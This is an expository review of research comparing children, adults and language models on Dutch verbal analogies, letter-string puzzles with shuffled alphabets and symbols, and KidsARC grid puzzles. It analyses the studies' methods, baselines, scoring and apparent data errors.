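The two raters found errors in 17 of the 872 items, but they checked only items whose difficulty was more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average. An item with two defensible answers can still have ordinary difficulty, perhaps because its other options are easy to reject. In the analogy "giant is to mountain as dwarf is to mouse", the intended relation is a shared size, so any other small thing among the options would be just as good an answer.

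The number of faulty items still in the set can only be guessed. If the difficulties follow a bell curve, about 117 of the 872 items fell outside the cutoff, and the raters judged roughly one in seven of those faulty. If faults were five times rarer among the other 755 items, about 22 faulty items would remain, or 2.6% of the 855 items in the final set. That many could change the order of two solvers with similar scores, but they couldn't produce a gap of 20 or 30 points.

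The raters rejected items that required knowledge they thought children in general would lack. The researchers did not check whether each child knew the relations in the remaining items, and in the preprint they recommend testing knowledge directly in both children and models. Without such a test, the study can't show whether twelve-year-olds do better than younger children because they reason better or because they know more words. It also can't show whether reasoning or vocabulary explains the gap between twelve-year-olds and models.

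### The models and their scores

The table shows the share of items each model solved with the full analogy and with C alone. The years show when each model came out.

| Model | Year | Items | Full analogy | C only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobBERT | 2020 | 680 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3 | 2022 | 855 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| XLM-V | 2023 | 622 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Command-R | 2024 | 855 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Aya | 2024 | 855 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
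| GPT-4o | 2024 | 855 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 855 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2024–25 | 855 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but the version the researchers name in the preprint, text-davinci-003, dates from late 2022. All of these models are well behind current models, so the scores are weak evidence of what language models can do in late 2026. The scores are still useful for working out what the test measures.

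Johnson and colleagues put GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini at the adult level and the other five models at around the level of twelve-year-olds. But those five models' scores range from 0.55 to 0.67, a gap equal to roughly two years of development, since children's scores in the study's tables rise by only about 0.06 a year.

The researchers also tested RobBERT and XLM-V somewhat differently. Both belong to the BERT family, which can't choose from a list, so the researchers took the most probable of five completed sentences as the answer. This only worked for items whose words the model could process, which left 680 items for RobBERT and 622 for XLM-V. The excluded items probably contain rarer words and may well be harder, in which case both models scored higher than they would have on the full test.

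The wording of the sentence also affects accuracy. For the preprint, the researchers tried five Dutch phrasings of "A is to B as C is to D", and XLM-V's accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.59. That difference is larger than the improvement children make in a year, but it is hard to see it as a difference in reasoning ability.

### What makes an item harder

If children and models find the same items difficult for the same reasons, that is some evidence that the test measures something similar in both. Johnson and colleagues looked at three features of the items.

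Semantic distance is how far apart the two pairs are in meaning. The pairs in "bowl is to dish as spoon is to silverware" are close because both are about kitchenware, while those in "wrench is to tool as sad is to mood" are far apart because tools and moods are unrelated. The researchers measured distance with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words from similar contexts close together. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is close to 0 when the meanings are similar.

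Distractor salience is how similar the wrong options are to the given word, compared with the right answer. It is high if, for example, "chicken" has a similarity of 0.7 to the wrong option, "egg", and 0.5 to the right answer, "coop".

Salient distractors lowered the accuracy of the children and most of the models to a similar degree. In a logistic regression on the odds of a correct answer, the coefficient for distractor salience was −2.65 for children and between −1.99 and −3.39 for six of the models. For children, raising salience by 0.1 lowers a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 54%.

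Distance affected the models much more than the children. The coefficient was −0.54 for children, −1.79 for Aya and −5.13 for XLM-V. An extra 0.1 of distance lowers a 60% chance of success to 59% for children but to 47% for XLM-V. Averaging over many children can shrink a coefficient, but that would presumably have shrunk the children's coefficient for salience too.

Claude showed neither effect. Gemini's results are probably unusable, because its coefficient for distance has a z-value (the coefficient divided by its standard error) of −4,536. Nobody could estimate a coefficient that precisely from 855 right-or-wrong answers, so the fitting procedure most likely failed.

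Accuracy showed no clear pattern across relation types. The researchers had expected analogies about categories ("lion is to tiger as dog is to wolf") to be easiest for everyone. Children did better on "compositional" items than on causal ones. GPT-3 did better on categorical than on compositional items, RobBERT did the reverse, and most models showed no reliable difference. The pattern may be unclear partly because the compositional group mixes parts and wholes ("gate is to city as door is to house") with functions ("pan is to cooking as pen is to writing") and characteristics ("skyscraper is to high as lead is to heavy").

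The effect of distance is the most informative of these results. A solver that looks only at C and the options ignores A and B, so the distance in meaning between the two pairs shouldn't affect its answers. The preprint confirms this for GPT-3 and XLM-V. Which items they solved with C alone depended on the distractors, not on distance. With the full analogy, distance did affect which items they solved, so A and B must have influenced their answers. This doesn't prove relational reasoning, because a model could favor whichever option goes best with A, B and C together, and that method would also work better when the pairs are close in meaning.

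### What the C-only test can show

With A and B hidden, the models solved between 28% and 62% of the items, and adults solved 57% (56% in the paper's closing discussion). The overlap between the items adults could solve this way and those each model could solve ranged from 49% to 71%.

Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a solver can find the right option from C alone in a share k of the items and guesses among five options in the rest. The expected score is then k + 0.2(1 − k). XLM-V's score of 0.28 gives k = 0.10, Claude's 0.60 gives k = 0.50, and the adults' 0.57 gives k = 0.46. The true shares may be higher, because tempting distractors would make guesses succeed less than one time in five. Still, chance could account for most of the BERT-type models' correct answers without A and B, though the researchers stress that these models solved nearly 30% of the items this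 way.

Luck can't be the main explanation for the strongest models' scores, but memory might be part of it. The researchers left GPT-4 out of the preprint because it solved more than 70% of the items with C alone. They attributed this to contamination, since they had tested earlier OpenAI models on the same analogies several times. They also put their model data online in 2023, before five of the eight models in the 2025 study came out. But contamination isn't needed to explain scores of around 60%, since adults who had never seen the items did almost as well.

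Success with C alone shows that an item can be solved by association, but not that a solver who sees the whole item solves it that way. Nobody would conclude from the adults' 57%, for example, that adults solve these analogies by association. Take "gate is to city as door is to ?" An adult who sees only "door" might choose "house" because the two go together. Given the whole item, the same adult might choose "house" because a door is part of a house, as a gate is part of a city.

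Researchers in language processing have had the same argument. In natural language inference, a model classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Models did well when they were given only the second sentence, and many researchers took this as a sign that models given both were not really reasoning. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested this with a model called RoBERTa, which got 70% right on a standard dataset with one sentence and 91% with both.

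They then picked examples that could probably be solved without the first sentence, and rewrote that sentence so that the correct answer changed. In one example, the second sentence describes a girl riding an ox in a desert. The original first sentence contradicts this by placing her in a green field, and the edited version implies it by placing her on the ox in the Sahara. A model that ignored the first sentence would keep giving its old answer, which would now be wrong. RoBERTa got at least 76% right on five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% on the sixth, where the answer changed from "neither" to "implies".

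In their view, partial-input success is a warning sign that a model might be ignoring the context, but it doesn't prove that it is. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets, and its conclusion is less reassuring. It finds that models given the full input may still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data. Whether they do so on word analogies therefore has to be determined separately.

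The same kind of edit would be easy to make here. Changing the first pair from "horse is to stable" to "cow is to milk", while keeping "chicken" and its five options, would change the answer from "coop" to "egg". A solver that uses only the C term, "chicken", would give the same answer both times and so get at most one right.

### Taking out the items that C gives away

Johnson and colleagues instead removed the items each model had solved with C alone and checked its score on the full versions of the rest. The score fell, as one would expect if the model relied on association. But almost any solver's score would fall, because items where C points to the right answer tend to be easier however one solves them.

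With the full analogy, Claude solved 0.86 × 855 ≈ 735 items. These included 0.80 × 343 ≈ 274 of the 343 items it had missed with C alone, and 735 − 274 = 461, or 90%, of the 512 it had already solved. If Claude had still been answering by association with C, it would have scored close to zero on the 343 and close to 100% on the 512. Seeing A and B turned about 274 wrong answers into right ones and about 51 right answers into wrong ones.

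The next table gives the same calculation for the other models, along with the children's scores on the items each model missed with C alone.

| Model | Items missed with C only | Model's score on these | Model's score on the others | Age 7, same missed items | Age 12, same missed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobBERT | 484 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| XLM-V | 447 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
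| Command-R | 494 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Aya | 435 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 359 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 343 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 321 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

GPT-3 is missing because its figures are inconsistent. A C-only score of 0.31 on 855 items leaves about 590 items, but the published table lists 359, the same number as for GPT-4o. The two models' standard deviations also match, both for the full analogy and for C alone, so some of GPT-4o's figures may have ended up in GPT-3's row by mistake.

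Every model in the table did far better than chance on items it had answered wrongly from C alone, so association with C can't explain those scores. It may still explain a good deal of the weaker models' overall performance, since Aya and XLM-V scored about 25 points higher on items they had answered correctly from C alone. For Claude the difference is 10 points, and some of that must come from those items being easier.

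The models may still have used A and B in some cruder way than carrying a relation over to C. One simple method is arithmetic on word vectors, which subtracts A from C, adds B, and chooses the option nearest to the result. In the preprint, this method did worse than seven-year-olds, so it is too weak to explain the models' scores, though a large model could have better shortcuts.

### Children on the filtered items

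Each model's test excludes the items that it solved from C alone, so the models are scored on different items. Claude's 0.80 and Gemini's 0.73 therefore don't show that Claude is better. The children's scores vary between columns for the same reason. Twelve-year-olds score 0.55 on the items left for XLM-V and 0.40 on those left for Gemini, because Gemini solved more items from C alone and so fewer easy ones remained.

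The comparison with children also puts the models at a disadvantage, because Johnson and colleagues did not give children the C-only test. The filter therefore removes each model's easy correct answers, including lucky guesses, but not the children's. Even so, Claude beat twelve-year-olds by 36 points on its filtered set. The four weaker models in the table scored close to twelve-year-olds, with Aya slightly ahead and the other three slightly behind.

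On the sets left by the three strongest models, seven- and eight-year-olds scored below the 20% that blind guessing would give. Johnson and colleagues had expected this because children that age usually rely on association. Their reasoning is sound, though limited. To score below chance, children must be drawn to wrong options. If a model shown only "chicken" picks "egg", a seven-year-old may pick it too.

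But the scores may be below chance because the Rasch formula does not account for guessing. If the children's scores are predictions from that formula, their averages on a set of very hard items will be below 20% even if the children found no distractor especially appealing.

The spread of the scores fits this explanation. On Gemini's leftover items, seven-year-olds average 10% with a standard deviation of 27 points. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 30 points, which would require every score to be 0% or 100%. So most of the scores must be near zero. The formula gives such scores for hard items, but real seven-year-olds choosing among five options would rarely score that low. The platform stores how often players chose each option, and breaking those records down by age could show whether the youngest children actually favored the associative answers.

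### Different mistakes

When two solvers both get an item wrong, they may or may not fall for the same distractor. Johnson and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases in which the two agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With four wrong options, two solvers picking at random would agree about 25% of the time. According to the preprint, GPT-3 chose the children's favorite distractor in 39% of its errors, which gives κ ≈ (0.39 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 0.19. XLM-V's 33% gives about 0.11.

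Models and most children chose "pants" instead of the correct answer, "closet", for "pencil is to pencil case as sweater is to ?". On "stem is to plant as snout is to ?", children and GPT-3 chose "paws", while XLM-V chose the correct answer, "mouse".

The larger comparison in 2025 gave similar results. Models of the same type tended to make the same mistakes, and none closely matched the children. GPT-4o and Gemini somewhat resembled adults, but there were only about four adults per item, so more data could easily change this.

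Johnson and colleagues infer that the models and the children solve the analogies by different mechanisms. That may be right, but two solvers that both rely on association can still disagree because their associations differ. A child learns what goes with "sweater" from getting dressed, while a model learns it from text. It would also help to know how often one half of the children agrees with the other half. If children's favorite distractors vary a lot from group to group, no model could match them closely.

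### From "like children do" to a more cautious conclusion

In the 2023 preprint, Stevenson and colleagues tested six models on 622 items. GPT-3 and XLM-V did best, scoring at around the level of eleven-year-olds, but fell to about the level of ten-year-olds after the C-only filter. The researchers concluded that the models "tend to solve verbal analogies by association with C like children do" and counted this as evidence against emerging analogical reasoning.

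Part of their case was an experiment they left out of the 2025 version. They swapped the middle terms, turning "key is to keyboard as page is to book" into "key is to page as keyboard is to book". The old distractors in this example were all related to "page", not to the new last term, "keyboard". GPT-3 still scored 0.50 and XLM-V 0.49 on the swapped items. The researchers then took items that both models had solved in either order but not with C alone, and replaced the distractors with words related to the new last term, such as "typing" and "piano" for "keyboard". On the 34 items that passed their checks, GPT-3 fell to 0.38 and XLM-V to 0.29.

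This is weaker evidence of association than it looks, because the two scores amount to about 13 and 10 correct answers, and guessing would give about 7. XLM-V's result is not reliably different from chance, and with so few items neither score is precise. The swap also replaces a clear relation with a vague one. A key is part of a keyboard, but a key and a page have little in common except that each is part of something. People might find these items harder too, but the researchers did not test people on them.

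By 2025 the conclusion had softened. Johnson and colleagues say that the models rely heavily on association, but that association doesn't fully explain their performance and their errors differ from children's. Stronger models account for much of the change, since no model in the preprint scored near 0.85. But the models' errors had shown little agreement with children's from the start. In the preprint the researchers described this as some overlap, and in 2025 as a sign of different mechanisms.

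Neither version contains direct evidence that these children solved these items by association. That part of the comparison comes from earlier research, such as eye-tracking studies in which children up to about eight looked first at C and sometimes ignored A and B. Most of the children in the Dutch sample were older than that. Giving them the C-only test would show what share of the items they could solve without the first pair, which might well be close to the adults' 57%.

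## Letter-string puzzles chosen to need little knowledge

If "ab" changes to "ac", what does "gh" change to? Most people answer "gi", because the last letter of the first pair moves one place along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these letter-string analogies in the 1980s as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. They have the same A:B::C:? form as the Dutch word problems but don't require facts such as where chickens live. Solvers need to know only the order of the letters, which researchers can show on the screen.

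In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) compared children, adults and language models. They chose letter-string puzzles because these need little knowledge. They also needed puzzles in text, because models still did badly on picture analogies made for children.

The researchers also tested transfer, which means applying a learned rule to new material. Someone who understands "ab changes to ac" as a move to the next letter should be able to make the same move in any ordered list. They therefore wrote each puzzle in three alphabets, with Latin as the starting point. They used Greek to test near transfer, since its letters look somewhat like Latin ones but were unfamiliar to the children. To test far transfer, they invented an "alphabet" of twelve keyboard symbols, beginning with * @ % !.

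### Five puzzles in three alphabets

These are the five Latin puzzles. The Greek and symbol versions use the same rules.

| Example | Target | Expected answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab → ac | gh | gi | Move the last letter one place on |
| cd → ccee | mn | mmoo | Move the last letter one place on and double both |
| ef → eh | kl | kn | Move the last letter two places on |
| de → dff | gh | gii | Move the last letter one place on and double it |
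| cd → bd | mmnn | llnn | Move the first letter one place back, in a string that is already doubled |

The children were 42 seven- to nine-year-olds from one Montessori school in the Netherlands, who worked on tablets. Because children this age have difficulty reading, the researchers gave the instructions aloud, which removed most of the reading that the Dutch word game required. They also tested 62 adults online. Everyone saw the alphabet before the puzzles and did two practice items without feedback.

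The researchers tried 15 models and based their main results on four of the better ones. They ran each of the four 54 times, shifting the letters a little each time, so that "ab" might become "bc". The runs show how stable a model's score is when the letters change, whereas testing 54 children shows how much solvers differ from one another.

The table gives the average share of puzzles solved.

| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
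|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Children | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o and Llama outscored eight-year-olds on the Latin alphabet, but the eight-year-olds outscored all four models on the symbols, so a test with only one of these alphabets would have given a different answer about who is better at analogies depending on which was used. The children's scores hardly depended on the alphabet. With five puzzles per alphabet, their symbol average is only accurate to about 9 points either way, and practice may have hidden a small drop, because the same five rules came up in the same order each time. But a drop as large as GPT-4o's would have been obvious.

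The Rasch formula gives a rough estimate of this difference. GPT-4o's drop from 0.85 to 0.48 is a fall of 1.8 units on the Rasch scale, and the children's change from 0.62 to 0.67 is a rise of 0.2. Compared with the Latin puzzles, the symbol puzzles were therefore about two units harder for GPT-4o than for the children. An increase of two units in difficulty lowers a solver's chance of success from 50% to 12%. The two sets can't both be fair measures of one ability in the two groups, but the scores don't show which set is unfair. Models may be unusually good with the Latin alphabet because it appears so often in their training data, or something about the symbols may cause them to make errors.

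One follow-up test suggests that the models did poorly on symbols partly because of how the list was ordered. The researchers rearranged the symbols to follow their order in Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a number. On a small set of items, Claude's symbol score rose from 0.40 to 0.72, the same as its Greek score, and Gemma's rose from 0.04 to 0.36. GPT-4o's didn't change and Llama's barely did. A solver that reads the order from the list it is given should score the same with either arrangement. Claude apparently drew on an order it had picked up in training, which supports the researchers' view that the models depended on familiar sequences. The size of Claude's drop on symbols therefore depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of list.

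### Finding a neighbor in the list

A solver might fail the symbol puzzles only because it can't follow the order of the list. Stevenson and colleagues checked this with their Next-Previous Letter Task, in which they gave the models an ordered list and asked which letter or symbol came after a given one, before it, or two places along.

The models had little trouble naming the previous symbol, so an inability to find it can't explain their failures on puzzles that use that rule. They struggled to name the symbol two places along, which may well be why they failed the one puzzle in five that requires it. If a model always solved that puzzle with Latin letters and never with symbols, its average would fall by 0.20. Claude's average fell by 0.22, so this weakness could explain nearly all of that drop. The other three models' averages fell by 0.37 to 0.52, so at least 0.17 of each drop must have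 another explanation.

The second check, the Rule Check Task, used analogies with a single rule, such as "c changes to e, what does h change to?" Some of the main puzzles combine a shift with a doubling, so a solver might fail them despite managing each rule separately. With Latin letters, the models could apply all six rules tested. With symbols, they could still apply both doubling rules, so they had understood the puzzle format. But they had trouble with single rules that moved a symbol back or two places on, and some also had trouble moving to the next symbol, so combining rules was not their main problem.

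The Rule Check is itself an analogy test, so it can't serve the same purpose as the knowledge checks in research with young children. It is more useful in combination with the first check. The models could say which symbol came before another when asked directly, but they often failed when they had to work out from an example that "previous" was the rule and then apply it. The researchers conclude that the models did not carry over the idea of an alphabet as an ordered sequence. A narrower explanation is that the models could use a relation once someone had named it, but couldn't recognize it from two symbols and a list.

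The researchers designed these checks for the models. The children got more than a third of the Latin puzzles wrong, and there is no similar evidence on whether they lost their place in the alphabet, missed the rule or made a typing mistake.

### Answers that count as wrong

Letter-string puzzles have no strictly correct answer. If "ab" changes to "ac", the rule could be "replace the last letter with c", which would change "gh" to "gc". Stevenson and colleagues call this the literal rule and count it as an error because people seldom prefer it. The table shows each kind of answer as a share of all answers in the three alphabets.

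| Group | Expected answer | Literal rule | Only one of the rules applied | Wrong rule, or a copied string | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Children | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

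A further 5% of the children's answers were empty.

If literal answers counted as correct, GPT-4o would score 0.78 overall, Llama 0.68, the children 0.66, Claude 0.63 and Gemma 0.59, so the children would no longer be ahead of most of the models. But the literal rule is also the only consistent rule available to a solver that can't use the order of the list, since "replace the last letter with c" works without any alphabet. The models' literal answers were probably a fallback if they occurred mainly with symbols, but if they were just as common with Latin letters, they may reflect a preference for a different rule.

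The children's wrong answers were harder to classify than the models' and differed more from the expected answer. Asked "cd changes to bd, what does mmnn change to?", three children wrote "mm" instead of the expected "llnn". GPT-4o's wrong answers on this puzzle and its variants included "lmmn", which is partly right. The children may have used a strategy that the researchers hadn't thought of. According to the researchers, nobody had given letter-string analogies to children before, so there was no list of children's typical mistakes to use for comparison.

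### Who the procedure helped

The researchers tried to treat children and models alike, but several differences remained.

| Difference | Which side it could favor |
|---|---|
| The researchers spoke to the children and showed them how the tablet worked | Children, although models don't need help with reading |
| They called the Greek letters and symbols "secret code" letters, but only to children | Children |
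| Only the models received the example "if a changes to b, then j changes to k" | Models |
| The researchers tried five wordings on the models and kept the one that worked best overall | Models |
| The models received Greek letters as names ("alpha, beta") and people saw the characters | Probably models |
| The models had to answer in at most ten tokens, with no working | Children |

The wording of the instructions made a large difference to the models' scores. Averaged over the four models, scores ranged from 0.52 with the worst of the five wordings to 0.74 with the best. The children were not tested with five wordings to find the one that suited them best.

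Using the names of the Greek letters could have helped or hurt the models. The researchers chose names because the models could recite the Greek alphabet in that form, so the models had memorized an order that the children hadn't. But names take more tokens than single letters, and a four-letter answer in Greek might have hit the ten-token limit.

Most of these differences applied equally in all three alphabets. They could have raised or lowered a group's scores overall, but they can't easily explain why the models' scores fell from Latin to symbols while the children's did not. The "secret code" wording could explain this, because it was used only with the new alphabets. The researchers attribute the models' failure to not treating the symbols as an alphabet, and they had more or less told the children to do so. Adults scored 0.89 on the symbols without this hint, but eight-year-olds might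 have needed it. Giving the hint to the models, or withholding it from another group of children, would be an easy way to test whether it made the difference.

The models also saw their earlier puzzles and answers along with each new one, so that they could learn during the test as people do. This helped in most cases, but not on the symbols. In a small comparison, Llama scored 0.20 on the symbols with the earlier puzzles and 0.43 without them, and Gemma scored 0.04 with them and 0.20 without. Showing the earlier puzzles may therefore explain part of the two models' very low symbol scores. But Llama's 0.43 was well below the 0.67 it scored on the Latin alphabet under the same conditions.

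### Shuffled alphabets and adult solvers

The debate that the Stevenson study joined began with comparisons between language models and adults. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared GPT-3 with people on several kinds of analogy and found that it matched or beat them in most settings. They concluded that the model had acquired an ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them. The work appeared in a journal in 2023 and drew a lot of press coverage.

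Their letter strings were longer than the ones Stevenson's group later gave to children, and they involved six kinds of change:

- extending a sequence
- moving the last letter forward
- moving the first letter back
- removing a repeated letter
- replacing a letter that is out of place
- sorting

The critics mainly worried that GPT-3 had been trained on similar puzzles, or at least the ordinary alphabet, too often for its success to show reasoning about anything new. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet into a new order beginning x y l k w b, and also used steps of two places instead of one. GPT-3 solved fewer than one in ten of these puzzles on four of the six kinds of change. It did well only on sorting and on removing a repeated letter, which require no letters that aren't already in the string. The 121 students they tested did about as well as on the original puzzles.

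Hodel and West did not think that scoring below people proves a model can't reason. They pointed out that adults would probably outscore children on the same test, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason. They used the students' scores only to confirm that the altered puzzles were still reasonable.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of this test. (Melanie Mitchell is also one of Stevenson's co-authors.) They made 28 shuffled alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and added lists of symbols. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the simplest puzzles, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy stayed roughly level across the alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all on symbols.

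People did worse on more complicated puzzles. When the target string also differed in some other way, such as running backwards, people solved only 36% and GPT-4 27%. People's accuracy on these puzzles also dropped when the alphabet consisted of symbols. So people were steadier than models mainly on puzzles that people find easy.

Lewis and Mitchell also found that adults sometimes follow the literal rule. In a sample of 184 wrong answers from people, 39% fitted some alternative rule, often a literal one, compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3. In Stevenson's study, adults and children almost never gave literal answers, but the models did. The strings in the two studies differ in length and in the rules behind them, so the use of literal rules probably depends on the puzzle as much as on the solver.

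### A model that writes code

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the shuffled alphabets test counting. They argued that solving such a puzzle requires converting each letter to its position in the new alphabet, and language models were known to be bad at counting. They gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs.

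In one example from Webb and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the reply, "qahv" changes to "qahm" and the solver has to change "kwbf" in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code that looked up the letters' positions in the shuffled alphabet. Counting from zero, "qahv" was 12, 13, 14, 15 and "qahm" was 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 inferred that the last letter moves two places on and correctly answered "kwbt". Nobody had told it to use code, or that positions mattered.

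When GPT-4 could use code, it did about as well as people. Without code it solved 21.7% of the puzzles, and the version with code solved 22.5% when the researchers told it not to use any. Letting GPT-4 reason step by step in words helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than people. GPT-4's training data might have included this alphabet, so Webb and colleagues also tried a new one, with nearly identical results.

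In the preprint, GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles. It solved 64 of 80 on four of the six kinds of change, and 9 of its 16 errors there came from extending a sequence by a step of two. In those nine cases it had not used code to measure the step. This is good evidence for the counting explanation. It solved only 6 of 40 on the other two kinds, replacing an out-of-place letter and sorting. Most of its wrong answers there fitted a valid alternative rule, so the scoring may explain these errors better than counting does.

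Lewis and Mitchell reject the argument about counting. They say a solver needs to know only which letter comes next in the alphabet it has been given, not that b is the sixth letter. They cite Hofstadter and Mitchell's rule that letter-string "problems should not depend on arithmetical facts about letters". They also gave GPT-4 a check much like Stevenson's. In shuffled alphabets, the model named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time.

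Webb and colleagues report an apparently contrary result. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, for distances between −2 and 2, it was right 10.8% of the time, which is worse than picking one of those numbers at random. But naming the next letter only requires applying a relation given in the question, whereas finding the distance between two letters requires working out the relation, which a solver must do before it can apply it. GPT-4 could apply a relation but not work one out, and one would expect the same pattern if Stevenson's models had trouble recognizing a rule from an example.

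The difficulty is hard to dismiss as mere counting, because inferring the relation between A and B is a step in solving an analogy. A solver that can't see that one letter comes two places after another has failed at part of the task. Still, GPT-4 without code was somewhat like a child who doesn't know where chickens live, although its prompt included the whole alphabet. By the standard psychologists apply to children, its failures are weak evidence that it couldn't compare relations.

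GPT-4 does solve the puzzles when it can use code, but that is a different test. A program finds each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet, which leaves a very familiar kind of number series, and the alphabet was shuffled to remove familiarity. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve strange problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 thought of this conversion by itself. That is a fair defense of GPT-4's reasoning, and they concede that a person would not write code to count items in a list.

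The defense is not enough for a comparison with children, who had to locate symbols in an unfamiliar list without help, while GPT-4 could use code to do so. It supports the claim that GPT-4 could form the analogy, but it means that the children and GPT-4 did not take the same test. Researchers could make the test the same again by printing a number under each symbol for both children and models. If counting was the obstacle, the gap between them should shrink.

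### Newer models on the shuffled alphabet

All of this evidence comes from models released by 2024. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave the Webb group's shuffled-alphabet puzzles to five recent models. Each model received 600 puzzles with steps of one place and 600 with steps of two.

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
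| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

The configurations in the study differ in reasoning effort, which sets how much a model works through a problem before it answers, but not in access to code. Even at low effort, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the puzzles with steps of one. For comparison, people in the Webb group's experiment solved 51.5% of the puzzles with steps of two. That figure probably understates what people can do, since Hodel and West's students did well on the same kind of puzzle.

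The best language models can now use an unfamiliar alphabet almost without error, and they don't need a program to do the counting. GLM-5.3, however, still lost half its score when the steps went from one to two.

Some of the low scores may again come from the answer key, since Long and colleagues accepted only the exact expected answer. Most of the models did worst on puzzles that required replacing a letter that was out of place. With steps of two, Qwen solved 3% of these and GLM 7%. The older GPT-4 with code had missed all 20 of its puzzles of this kind, but 16 of its answers fitted another valid rule. Without these puzzles, Qwen's average for steps of two would be about 75% instead of 63%.

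They also used only one alphabet, which Hodel and West had published in 2023. It may be in the newer models' training data, which would make it less novel for them than it was for GPT-3. Testing them on a newly shuffled alphabet, like the second one the Webb group tried with GPT-4, would show whether this affects the results.

These results don't overturn the comparison with children, because the conditions were so different. Stevenson's models had ten tokens for an answer and no room to work anything out, while a child could look back at the list and count with a finger. GPT-5.4 would probably do well on the fifteen puzzles the children solved, since its own were longer and more varied, but Long and colleagues did not use those fifteen and tested no children. If a current model scored as well with symbols as with the Latin alphabet, that would remove the clearest sign in Stevenson's study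 that the puzzles measured something different in children and models. It would not be enough to show that children and models solve the puzzles in the same way.

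## Grid puzzles that children see as pictures and models read as numbers

Children and models both received the letter-string puzzles as text. In colored-grid puzzles, children see a picture, while most models get rows of digits.

The best-known puzzles of this kind are in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a hidden change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid, building the answer cell by cell rather than choosing from a set of options. Chollet tried to make comparisons between people and AI fair by requiring only basic knowledge of things like objects, counting and simple geometry. The puzzle files store each cell as a digit from 0 to 9, which people see as a color. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025)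 points out that the choice of colors is arbitrary and that no puzzle depends on facts about them.

### Sixteen puzzles in a science museum

ARC is too hard for young children, so Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues made two sets of eight easier puzzles, called KidsARC, for *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?* (2024). The simple set, for ages four to eight, has three-by-three grids in which features such as color or position change. The concept set, for ages eight and up, has five-by-five grids and uses ideas such as inside and outside. Each puzzle gives only one example of the change, so it has the same A:B::C:? form as the word analogies.

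The researchers used tablets to test visitors to NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam. They read the instructions aloud to younger children. The room was noisy, the instructions varied, and some parents helped their children despite being asked not to.

The researchers also tested 40 open models and three from OpenAI, giving them the grids as digits. They dropped any person or model with more than two missing answers in a set. This removed 11 of 155 people and 17 of 43 models from the simple set. In the concept set, it removed 6 of 94 people and 23 of 43 models. Many models had produced badly formatted or irrelevant text instead of a grid.

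Removing these models probably raised the average model score. But a model could stay in the analysis with two of its eight answers missing, which would lower its score by 25 percentage points if they counted as wrong. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from failing to produce a grid, not from faulty reasoning.

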